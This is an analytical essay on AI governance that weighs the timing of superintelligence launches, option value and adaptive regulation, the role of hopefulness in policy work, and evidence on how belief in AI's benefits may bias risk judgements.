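Waiting for safety research is usually better than never launching superintelligence. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting, so c is about 2.5% a year, compared with almost nothing in *Astronomical Waste*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. At the same rate of progress, the best delay is eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and launching immediately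 is best if it is 5%. Launching immediately is also best at an initial risk of 50% if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, because too many people would die before superintelligence became much safer.

In the first two cases, the formula in Bostrom's appendix implies launching once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived to benefit. These two effects on average life expectancy cancel out.

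A larger benefit sometimes changes the answer. If people care about each future year 3% less than the one before it, the best delay for the 20% risk becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. But Bostrom finds that further increases soon make little difference, even if life becomes 1,000 or 10,000 times better. Similarly, in the delay model, once B is much larger than L, increasing B further changes almost nothing, and the decision depends on the risks and the harm from waiting.

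In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people now alive care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in exchange for living to 1,000, and says nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. His point about future generations is strong, because Bostrom's calculation treats a 19% risk of extinction as equal to the death of 19% of people, and the risk of extinction is much worse if you care at all about what happens afterwards.

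The demand for consent is reasonable too, but it is about who should decide, and people would disagree. Bostrom points out that the old, sick and poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. He also says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, because he leaves so much out.

### When a choice can't be undone

The government would do better to change its plans as it learned more than to choose how long to wait and stick to it, as it has so far. In one of Bostrom's later models, developers repeatedly test a finished system, launching it sooner if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This works better on average than choosing a launch date in advance. He expects safety research to be unusually productive once researchers can study the real system, so he tentatively recommends moving quickly until then and being ready to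 pause before releasing it widely.

The value of being able to act on later information is called option value, and it matters most when a choice is irreversible. Suppose a ministry could hand control of the electricity grid to an AI system but could never take it back. Doing so has a 70% chance of gaining £100 million and a 30% chance of losing £200 million, so going ahead now is worth £10 million on average. A year's trial would show whether the system works but reduce the gain to £90 million. Running the trial and going ahead only if it succeeds is worth £63 million on average.

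If the ministry could remove a bad system for £10 million, with no other loss, going ahead immediately would be worth £67 million and the trial would be a mistake. If a bad system can't be removed but a good one would bring £1 billion in benefits, and the trial still costs a tenth of the gain, going ahead is worth £640 million and waiting is worth £630 million. The argument for keeping options open is therefore weaker when the possible gains are very large, unless the possible loss is very large too.

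Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse this problem for a regulator who can't see everything a company learns. People learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. In their model, wider use is irreversible, and the company may gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than everyone else. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand in each period and changes as evidence comes in. This guarantee holds whatever the company privately learns. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments gives a similar guarantee.

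The regulator still has to decide where to set the cap, and the right level depends on how much good and harm the technology might do. An enthusiast and a doubter could therefore agree that there should be a cap but disagree about its level.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. People may die waiting for a cure, and Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. He also warns that computer hardware might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances more suddenly and dangerously once the pause ends.

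### Which policies depend on the benefits?

A policy is robust if it is worthwhile under widely differing beliefs about AI's benefits and risks. The table sorts some of the policies discussed so far. It uses Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year for the loss from delay, which suits someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

| Policy | How much its merit depends on B |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and outside audits | Hardly at all. They cost little and also catch ordinary failures. |
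| Building the means to stop AI development in an emergency | Not much until someone uses it, though it costs money and a government could abuse it. |
| A six-month pause before releasing a very powerful system | Not at all if it cuts a 10% risk to below about 8.9%. Otherwise it can. |
| A halt lasting 20 years | A great deal, unless the risk is very high. |
| Preparing the drug regulator for a rush of medicines | A great deal. On the earlier figures it needs a credence above 1%. |
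| Large public computing centres | A great deal, and also on whether they would speed up a dangerous race. |

With a 20-year halt, people now alive would lose about 39% of the benefits. If the halt cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would be worthwhile only if B were less than about 0.15L, but if it cut the risk from Irving's 50% to 5%, it would be worthwhile however large B was. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would consider the loss from a 20-year delay close to zero and might support the halt in both cases. People designing a policy like this need a reasonable estimate of the benefits, which could turn out to be low, because ignoring the benefits could lead to a terrible decision.

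For shorter slowdowns, the productivity of safety research may matter more than the size of the benefits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can do all of a company's programming and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, it assumes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of permanently losing control. In one plan, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the original path about a year late. By then it has four times as many computers, so it can match the original pace with a much smaller share of them and use the rest for safety and customers.

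If safety research is only just productive enough for a plan of this kind to meet its targets for risk and delay, Gan finds that the risk falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't weigh the risk against the loss, but the figures can serve as rough values for q, r and c. Delay is then the better choice for any B, since it would be worth giving up as much as 73% of the benefits. If the risk were only 1% at full speed and the same delay cut it to 0.1%, B would have to be less than about 7% of L for delay to be better. The two cases differ only in the risks, so two people could agree about the benefits and still disagree completely about this plan.

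Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Slowing down also leaves existing AI systems in use for longer before better ones replace them, which adds some risk. A regulator could limit the monthly risk and let the delay vary, or fix how developers divide their computing power and let the risk vary. Someone who thinks delay would be very harmful has a reason to prefer the second rule, but that rule could leave everyone in great danger if safety research turned out to be unproductive.

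Robust policies can still be bad. Bostrom warns that poorly designed rules could produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms but the risks stay the same. A rule can also outlast its usefulness, which was part of Ball's case against regulating early. The official could address both problems in her incident-reporting law by giving a named agency the staff to investigate reports and making the law expire after five years unless legislators renew it.

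## Does a hopeful view make governance work more effective?

Believing in AI's benefits might make people better at governance work, even where the size of those benefits doesn't affect which policy is right. Hopeful people might aim for something worth having, notice solutions that others miss, keep going after setbacks, or persuade more officials and voters.

"Hopeful" can describe two different attitudes, though. The health official could be confident that her incident-reporting law will pass and do some good, or she could believe that AI will bring extraordinary benefits. A campaigner for a worldwide halt might be sure of winning and expect only harm from AI, while an enthusiast might expect AI to cure most diseases and assume that legislators will ignore her. The benefit requirement is about expecting good things from AI, so evidence that it helps to have confidence in your own project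 doesn't support it.

### Knowing where to go

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* that nobody can create a good future without a vision of what it looks like. They worry that pessimistic scientists will treat AI as a lost cause and leave others to shape it. They cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one.

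Schneier and Sanders describe a fairly modest vision. Their examples include translation for neglected languages, tools that help legislators hear from more constituents, and protein structure prediction. They also want scientists to document and resist harmful uses of AI. Someone could do all of this without expecting anything like Amodei's compressed century. Schneier and Sanders also offer little evidence that pessimists stay away, and Bengio's fears led him to found a nonprofit.

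An approach called ideal governance relies more on a long-term goal, working back from what the institutions that govern AI should eventually look like to what people should do now. Suppose machines could do most jobs. A government that wants people to keep the interesting jobs should encourage AI that works alongside people, while a government that would like everyone to stop working should consider a universal basic income. The two governments might need different policies this year even if they agree completely about what AI will be able to do.

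A picture of a good future is clearly useful for this kind of work, but the planner can accept the benefits as a premise without believing in them. Other governance work needs a much less detailed picture. The Illinois legislators, for example, only had to know that they didn't want companies collecting fingerprints without consent.

A very detailed vision can also do harm, since people want different kinds of lives and a planner who becomes attached to a utopia may sacrifice too much for it. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that we shouldn't aim for a specific utopia because we don't know enough about what the best future would be. Defenders of ideal governance can reply that a vision can leave people free to live as they like, and that planners can revise it. This seems right, but that kind of vision is rather general, such as a world where people share AI's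 gains widely and can still correct their mistakes.

Rudolf and Florence want hopeful visions for a different reason. They think gloomy ones might be self-fulfilling, as in the myth of Oedipus, whose father tried to have him killed because of a prophecy that Oedipus would kill him. Oedipus therefore grew up without knowing his father and killed him in a chance meeting. They say warnings about AI can attract people to the technology. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, helped get him interested in the field. AI models also learn from what people write about AI, so they might learn to behave as the warnings predict.

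Hopeful visions attract people too. DeepMind's founders wanted to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", and their ambition helped start the race that many people in AI governance now want to slow. The worry about what models learn from their training data applies more to gloomy views than to hopeful ones, but a company could address it by choosing that data carefully, whatever its policy staff believe.

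### Solutions that depend on AI

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* that people who plan for safety should count on AI's help. He starts from the claim that nothing else will matter unless superintelligence is steerable. He concludes that in every future worth planning for, people will have very powerful AI that does what they want, which they can use on their other problems.

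Drexler gives software security as an example. A superintelligent system could exploit any flaw in a program, so reliable security requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program does what it should. Engineers have far too much software to verify by hand, but AI could do it on a large scale. Drexler also thinks that AI could help countries deploy defences quickly enough to stabilize an arms race, and that the prospect of abundance could give them less reason to fight over resources.

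Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 30% chance of learning to steer superintelligence, and that their chance of making software secure is 10% without its help and 80% with it. The chance of solving both problems is then 30% times 80%, or 24%, because people who can steer the AI can also use it to fix the software. Multiplying 30% by 10% would leave out that help and give only 3%.

Drexler says he isn't an optimist. He distinguishes spectators, who debate the odds of success, from participants, who ask what success would require and look for ways to get there. In Cohen and Bratman's terms, he accepts steerable superintelligence as a premise without claiming that it is likely, and that acceptance is enough for his planning.

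But participants also need to estimate the odds that steering will succeed. If it looked nearly impossible, the moratorium that Barnett and Scher want might be a better plan, and someone who has already assumed that steering will succeed can't compare the two. Drexler's starting point also leaves out futures in which superintelligence comes very late or never. A government that had put off fixing its software until AI could do it would be in trouble in those futures, or if attackers got powerful AI first.

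Drexler's argument shows that someone who dismisses AI's abilities could miss a good plan. But people who expect a catastrophe rarely dismiss those abilities, since they expect AI to be very capable.

### Keeping going after a setback

AI governance efforts often fail. People who carried on after the veto of SB 1047 saw its successor, SB 53, become law. Many other campaigns never recover, so it would be useful to know when carrying on is reasonable.

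Morton and Paul (2019) argue in *Grit* that people often quit because they lose confidence rather than because they lack willpower. Evidence about a long, difficult project is usually inconclusive, so reasonable people can differ over how much they need before changing their minds. Morton and Paul think that committing to a goal can make it rational to require more.

They imagine a student who hasn't decided whether to study English, physics or political science. One disastrous grade in English could be a good enough reason to rule it out. But once she has chosen physics, she should need much stronger evidence than one bad exam to conclude that she can't do it. The exam should still change how she studies, and if the bad results continue, she should eventually become much less confident.

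This doesn't justify believing whatever keeps you going. The higher threshold has no effect on evidence that was already compelling. For example, an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and always failed can't make it reasonable to expect a world-class running career by committing to one.

An advocate whose bill has just failed can use the same reasoning to keep believing that her efforts will eventually succeed, but that belief is about her efforts, not AI. Morton and Paul say that to commit to a goal in the first place, a person need only believe that success is possible. Their argument also wouldn't help the health official keep believing that many new medicines will arrive soon. She can't make them arrive by trying harder, so her commitment to preparing for them gives her no reason to discount bad news about drug discovery.

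Grit can be a mistake when failure would do serious harm. Morton and Paul retell a story about Princeton students struggling in organic chemistry, which matters for medical school admission. Advisers suggested dropping the course and taking it again later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students agreed, but Black students more often persisted, and many got low grades that put their admission at risk. In AI governance, persistence may harm other people. For example, a group might spend the last three years before powerful AI on a treaty that nobody will sign, when it could have worked on audits.

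*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul's account makes it hard to reconcile how a person should reason before committing with how she should reason afterward. For example, the same bad news might be enough to stop an official from starting a campaign but not enough to make her abandon it. A sensible precaution would be to have someone outside the campaign review it occasionally, since an outsider has no reason to require more evidence for abandoning it than for not starting it.

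Perhaps an advocate who doesn't believe the work will succeed could just hope that it will, or accept success as a premise. Morton and Paul doubt this, and call it keeping "two sets of books". They think acceptance works best when it makes people more careful, as in Bratman's example of someone who believes a ladder is sound but doesn't take that for granted before climbing it. Spending years on a novel that you believe will fail is more like climbing a ladder that you believe is broken. But they allow in a footnote that acting on an unlikely premise might be rational when success would be worth far more than any alternative, which could easily be true of preventing a catastrophe.

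Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, gives hope a larger role. She describes two novelists who were each rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree it's unlikely, but one gives up and the other continues. Rioux thinks both can be rational. The one who continues pays more attention to how good success would be than to how unlikely it is, and so gives the best outcome extra weight.

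She draws on a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets people weight probabilities according to their attitude to risk. Suppose an ambitious treaty would be worth 100 units and has a 10% chance of success, while a modest law would certainly be worth 15. On average the treaty is worth 10, so the law is the better choice. But someone who weights each outcome by the square root of its probability would multiply 100 by about 0.32, value the treaty at about 32 and keep working on it. That attitude to risk may be reason enough for a novelist to gamble with his own career, but an official needs a better reason to gamble with other people's safety.

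If Rioux is right, people can persist without expecting to succeed. She also quotes the psychologist Angela Duckworth, who distinguishes feeling that tomorrow will be better from resolving to make it better, and links grit to the resolve. Believing that AI will bring wonderful things is closer to the feeling, and could even make someone less inclined to act.

### Sober choices and cheerful work

Psychology experiments suggest that people's optimism changes between choosing a goal and pursuing it. In *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* (Taylor and Gollwitzer, 1995), 81 college students did one of two exercises. Some picked an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to end a relationship, and listed the likely consequences of acting or not acting. Others picked a project they had already decided on and planned when, where and how they would carry out its five main steps.

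All the students then rated how likely they and an average student were to have a car accident, get divorced, become depressed, develop a drinking problem or be mugged. Across the paper's three studies, people who had been weighing up a decision felt worse, saw themselves as more at risk and thought less of themselves than people who had been planning. People who did neither exercise usually fell in between. In this first study, however, that group was a class of 22 students who answered as a group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

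Gollwitzer and Kinney found something similar in an earlier experiment with a button and a light. The button had no effect on the light, but when the light came on often, people who had been planning a project thought they were controlling the light, while people who had been weighing up a decision didn't.

Taylor and Gollwitzer conclude that people think fairly realistically when they set goals and more positively when they carry them out. This seems a good arrangement for an office too. The health official should be realistic when she decides whether to prepare the drug regulator, and her staff can be positive while they build the new system. But the students were optimistic about themselves and their own lives, not about a technology, and the ratings don't show whether the planners went on to do better work.

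It may also be hard to confine optimism to the tasks where it helps. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) report that both frames of mind carry over to later, unrelated tasks. People who have been planning tend to give advantages more weight than disadvantages and to overestimate how much they control. Someone who has spent the morning planning the launch of an AI service in hospitals might therefore be a poor choice to assess its dangers that afternoon. The problem is worse for safety testers, because carrying out their work largely means judging risks.

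### What moves voters and officials

People who want to hear more hopeful stories about AI sometimes cite research on health messages. This research compares gain-framed messages, which describe the benefits of following advice (such as healthy skin if you use sunscreen), with loss-framed messages, which describe the risks of ignoring it. *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (2011, in print 2012) combined 94 studies in a meta-analysis and found that gain-framed messages were better at getting people to take steps to prevent illness. The correlation was 0.083, which means that if half of all the people take the advice, roughly 54% of those who see the gain-framed message do so, compared with 46% of those who see the loss-framed one. The framing made no difference to people's attitudes.

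Other health messages show a different pattern. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) combined 53 studies and found that loss-framed messages were slightly better at getting people to check for disease, with a correlation of 0.04. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) found no significant difference between the two framings across 32 studies with 11,814 participants.

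Even a large advantage for gain-framed messages would only weakly support the view that AI governance work requires believing AI could be extraordinarily beneficial, because the gains in these studies come from following the advice. The equivalent in AI governance would be telling legislators that incident reports will make hospitals safer. Curing cancer would be a benefit of AI itself, not of the policy legislators are asked to adopt.

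Experiments on AI messages are more relevant. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation, and measured whether people signed online petitions. The narratives changed which policies people preferred, in the expected directions, but made them less likely to sign petitions. Support for the most extreme petitions also fell. An advocate who changes someone's mind about AI therefore can't assume that the person will act, whether the message was hopeful or alarming.

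Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The regulations differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other questions. They favored safety in every country, though the result in China could have been due to chance.

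Respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare before they chose. So people can hear about the benefits and still want safety to come first. Those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This fits the idea that worry drives support for strict rules, although the survey can't establish that it does.

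Officials may differ from voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Many senior officials fit this description, so an advocate who acknowledges AI's benefits might do better in a ministry than at a public meeting. This is only a guess, because the survey compared regulations, not the people arguing for them.

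Some organisers think that appealing to public worry works better than appealing to hope. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article, describes a protest against the AI race in San Francisco that drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll it cites, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI. The organisers therefore want to start with jobs, children and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people who worry about AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with larger groups of voters.

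Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is much more wary of public alarm. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) argues that once AI becomes a prominent political issue, policy will depend more on the public's mood about prices, jobs and big companies than on the policy's merits. He thinks public pressure is good at blocking policies. A loose alliance, from Nashville artists to people who feared extinction, helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws, but its members agreed on little else. Because rules for the most advanced models need to be precise, Leicht would rather leave them to quiet compromise between experts and politicians. He concedes that this delays the public's say, and that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution, need public pressure.

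McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whoever has organised will shape the result. Both could be right, but about different policies. A campaigner can fill a hall with people who oppose a data centre, but it's hard to imagine them agreeing on the wording of an audit standard.

Leicht doesn't think that talking about the benefits is an easy alternative, because voters can easily see a lost job but struggle to trace faster drug discovery or economic growth back to AI. In *Failing the Future* (2026), he tells AI's supporters that they need both a better story about its benefits and a serious answer to the risks, including some regulation that a moderate politician could defend in a debate. This is almost the benefit requirement in reverse, since he asks people who believe in the benefits to take the dangers seriously if they want to persuade anyone.

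Leicht was just as doubtful that safety advocates could win support by changing their tone. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), he pointed out that safety rules polled well but that hardly any voters treated them as a priority. He warned that renaming AI safety "AI security" wouldn't win over Republicans if the proposals stayed the same. Opening an otherwise unchanged speech with a hopeful paragraph about cures would probably fail for the same reason.

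The politics had changed by the autumn of 2026, when alarm about AI spread and a White House accord recommended steps like the ones Amodei had proposed. Worry seems to have helped, but it's hard to say whether officials listened because of the fear itself or because of who expressed it, since some of the most prominent people sounding the alarm had spent years building AI and praising its benefits.

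Advocates can be useful to officials without sharing their enthusiasm for AI. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends looking for policies that reduce AI's risks and also serve goals the government already has. A government that wants growth might support AI for vaccine development, which could also protect people from engineered diseases. The experts who monitor AI for dangers can also help the government spot promising technologies, and any government has reasons to prepare for cyberattacks on essential services. Whittlestone insists that the other benefits must be genuine and that advocates shouldn't use them as a pretext.

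The health official could honestly make all of these arguments while giving extraordinary benefits a 5% chance. Acceptance can't fully replace belief here, though. She can write a plan that assumes a rush of new medicines without expecting one, but she would mislead a minister if she told him the medicines were coming. She can truthfully say that they might come, and that her incident-reporting law would do almost nothing to delay them.

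## Does believing in large benefits distort the assessment of risk?

Believing that AI could bring large benefits can help an official persuade a minister, but it could also make the official worse at judging AI's risks. This worry is half of the bias objection. Psychologists have studied one way it could happen, called the affect heuristic, which is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by one's overall feeling about it. For example, people who like nuclear power tend to think it is both more useful and safer than people who dislike it do.

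Usefulness is poor evidence of safety. If anything, the more useful things still in use should tend to be more dangerous, because people usually ban or abandon things that are dangerous and useless. The dangerous things that remain, such as cars and surgery, tend to be very useful.

In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people tend to think a thing is less risky the more beneficial they think it is, and that this depends on whether they like it. But their study couldn't show that the liking came before the judgments of risk and benefit. People might have weighed the benefits against the risks and given that overall judgment whether the researchers asked about risk or benefit.

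### Rushed students and one-sided passages

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reasoned that if people use their feelings as a shortcut, they should do so more when they are in a hurry. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and cigarettes, on a seven-point scale. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit.

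For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Across items, the correlation averaged −0.37 for the rushed students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 for the rushed students and 0.07 for the others. The difference was less clear when the researchers correlated each student's own ratings across items. These correlations averaged −0.45 for the rushed students and −0.33 for the others, a gap that could fairly easily be due to chance in such a small group.

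In a second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The low-risk passage on nuclear power described its safety record and the government inspectors at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't discuss the benefits.

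This tendency had many exceptions. The passages shifted the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the same direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how passages about benefits changed ratings of risk, and vice versa.

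| What people read about | Average change in the other rating | Did it fit the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk fell by 0.62 points | Yes |
| Low benefits | Risk fell by 0.14 points | No, it should have risen |
| High risks | Benefit fell by 1.01 points | Yes |
| Low risks | Benefit rose by 0.74 points | Yes |

Reading about risk also changed people's risk ratings more than reading about benefit changed their benefit ratings. After adjusting for initial ratings, the effects of passages describing high and low risk differed by about 2.8 points, compared with about 2.3 points for benefit.

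The result for high benefits matters most here because it suggests that people who hear how useful a technology is will tend to think it safer. If the result for low benefits carries over to AI, people who think the benefits are small won't exaggerate the dangers for that reason.

But 0.62 points on a ten-point scale is a small change, measured just after people read a paragraph about gas or preservatives. It is weak evidence of how a specialist who has studied AI for years would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause the effect. People may just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

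Some of the effect might be sensible. The high-benefit passage on nuclear power mentioned that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader could reasonably infer that it wasn't causing constant disasters. Readers can't make the same inference from benefits that haven't arrived, because a forecast that AI will cure cancer gives no information about how safely people have used AI.

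### The same pattern in opinions about AI

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about things AI might do within ten years, such as improving people's health or escaping human control. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios. In both groups, people who saw more benefit on average also saw less risk. Differences in perceived benefit account for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk among the public (r = −0.64) and 9% among the experts (r = −0.30).

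These figures probably overstate the affect heuristic. Each person rated a random selection of scenarios, and someone who got "destroys humanity" and "divides society" would report high risk and low benefit without being biased. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analyses the same German responses, also compares the 71 scenarios and finds a correlation of −0.52 between risk and benefit. But some scenarios, such as AI deciding about people's deaths, might really be both dangerous and useless.

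Even among experts, an inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit could result from who chooses to enter the field. Suppose opinions about AI's risks and benefits were unrelated, and 100 people held each of the four combinations of high and low. The 100 who thought AI was neither dangerous nor useful might well choose another career. If they did, half of the remaining people who saw large benefits would also see large risks, compared with all of those who saw small benefits. The two opinions would then be inversely related, even though neither had influenced the other.

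The experts' weaker correlation fits the idea that knowledge helps people judge risks and benefits separately. However, the researchers found these experts partly through their own contacts, and most were in Germany. The experts were more positive than the public overall, but more negative about a future in which AI divides society. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave that future an average of −78, while the public gave it −40.

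Estimates of risk and benefit don't always move in opposite directions. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* reports that people who saw more risk in medical AI had a more favourable attitude to it, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Expecting AI to be very capable is a reason to raise both estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did, while liking AI tends to raise the estimate of benefit and lower the estimate of risk. Amodei and Clark, who are frightened of AI, seem to be strongly influenced by their expectation that it will be very capable.

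Some evidence also suggests that disagreements about AI risk reflect more than mood. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

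These are substantive disagreements that evidence could help settle. But the analysis covers the arguments people gave in public, which may not be what convinced them. People's feelings could also greatly influence their forecasts about superintelligence.

### Why are AI experts more optimistic than the public?

The best-known comparison of experts with the public is a pair of 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, which McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) published as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. According to eWeek, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts and found that 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*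 (2025) adds that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

We can't tell from the surveys whether learning about AI makes people more optimistic or working on it makes them complacent, because people choose their careers. If people who were already excited about AI were about seven times as likely as everyone else to become experts, that alone would explain why 47% of experts are excited, compared with 11% of the public. A difference that large is plausible, since people who love horses are probably more than seven times as likely as others to become jockeys.

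To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask students about AI before they chose a career and again years later. Pew Research Center also cautions that its expert results represent only the experts who responded.

Although the experts were optimistic, they, like the public, wanted more personal control over AI and doubted that regulation would do enough. Expecting a positive effect over 20 years is also a much weaker belief than expecting AI to compress a century of medical progress into far fewer years, so the 56% may include many people who would not meet a strict version of the benefit requirement.

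### Wishes, money and careers

Motivated reasoning happens when a person's wish to reach a conclusion affects how they look for and weigh evidence. People rarely feel dishonest when they do it. A tester who hopes that a model is safe might respond to a worrying result by checking the test for flaws, and find some because nearly every test has them. The same tester might accept a reassuring result from a similar test without checking. Bengio gave an example when he admitted that he had played down AI's dangers because he needed to believe his work was harmless.

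Extra time may not protect against this. The Australian students relied less on their feelings when they could think for longer, but a clever person who strongly wants a reassuring answer can use the extra time to find more flaws in the worrying test.

Believing in extraordinary benefits could give someone a powerful wish of this kind. A researcher who thinks AI will cure her father's dementia has a strong reason to hope that it's safe to go ahead. But, as in the model of delay, she also has more to lose if a catastrophe prevents the cure. The belief gives her a reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk as well as a comforting one, and it's hard to say in general which desire will be stronger.

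Financial interests can affect a risk assessment even if nobody's beliefs change. An employee with shares in an AI company might keep quiet about a doubt, study a question that won't delay the next release, or interpret a borderline result favorably. But interests don't determine what people say. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI, although many of them presumably had money at stake. Some people also benefit from alarm, such as a campaigner whose donors are frightened or a consultant who sells safety audits. Institutions can have interests too, as when the law requires a regulator to promote an industry.

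If employers in AI governance turned away people who doubted the benefits, applicants would have a good career reason to profess the belief and a slightly weaker one to talk themselves into it. Managers would then learn very little from their staff's agreement about the benefits. Salvaggio's description of people apologising for their scepticism suggests that social pressure can have a similar effect without a formal rule.

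### What a filter does to a team

A hiring filter can change a group's judgement even if every member reasons well. Suppose 200 people apply to a government office that assesses AI risk. Half put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and half put it at 25%, so the average is 15%. Half are also enthusiastic about AI's benefits and half are doubtful, and the office hires only the enthusiasts.

If enthusiasm were unrelated to perceived risk, the average would stay at 15%. If 65 of the 100 enthusiasts are in the 5% group, the correlation between enthusiasm and perceived risk is −0.3, about what Brauner and colleagues found among experts. If 82 are, it is −0.64, as among the German public. The last column shows the chance that a five-person review panel, picked at random from those eligible, includes nobody who puts the risk at 25%.

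| Who can be on the panel | Average estimate of the risk | Chance that nobody on the panel says 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15% | 3% |
| Enthusiasts only, correlation −0.3 | 12% | 12% |
| Enthusiasts only, correlation −0.64 | 8.6% | 37% |

The office could now give different advice, even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a delay would halve the risk and lose 5% of AI's benefits. In the model of delay, this is worthwhile at a risk of 15% or 12%, however large the benefits are. At 8.6%, it's worthwhile only if the benefits are less than about nine times the further loss in a catastrophe. An office full of enthusiasts is also more likely to think the benefits are larger than that, so the filter affects the decision through the estimates of both risk and benefits.

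The loss of dissent may be worse than the change in the average. A single member who puts the risk at 25% makes the panel hear reasons it might otherwise never consider.

The objection to the filter is that it changes the office's estimate without anyone having checked whether the change makes it more accurate. The example doesn't show that 15% is the right answer. The enthusiasts may know more, in which case hiring them could bring the office closer to the truth.

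The size of the problem depends on how strict the requirement is. If the office rejected only applicants who thought extraordinary benefits were impossible, it might turn away four out of 200. Even if all four put the risk at 25%, the average estimate among the remaining applicants would fall only to 14.8%. A requirement this weak does little damage, but it also hardly changes who gets hired.

### Fear can bias people too

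In the replication, reading about high risks lowered people's benefit ratings by 1.01 points, a larger effect than reading about high benefits had on their risk ratings. People who spend all day thinking about catastrophe may therefore underrate how much AI could help medicine.

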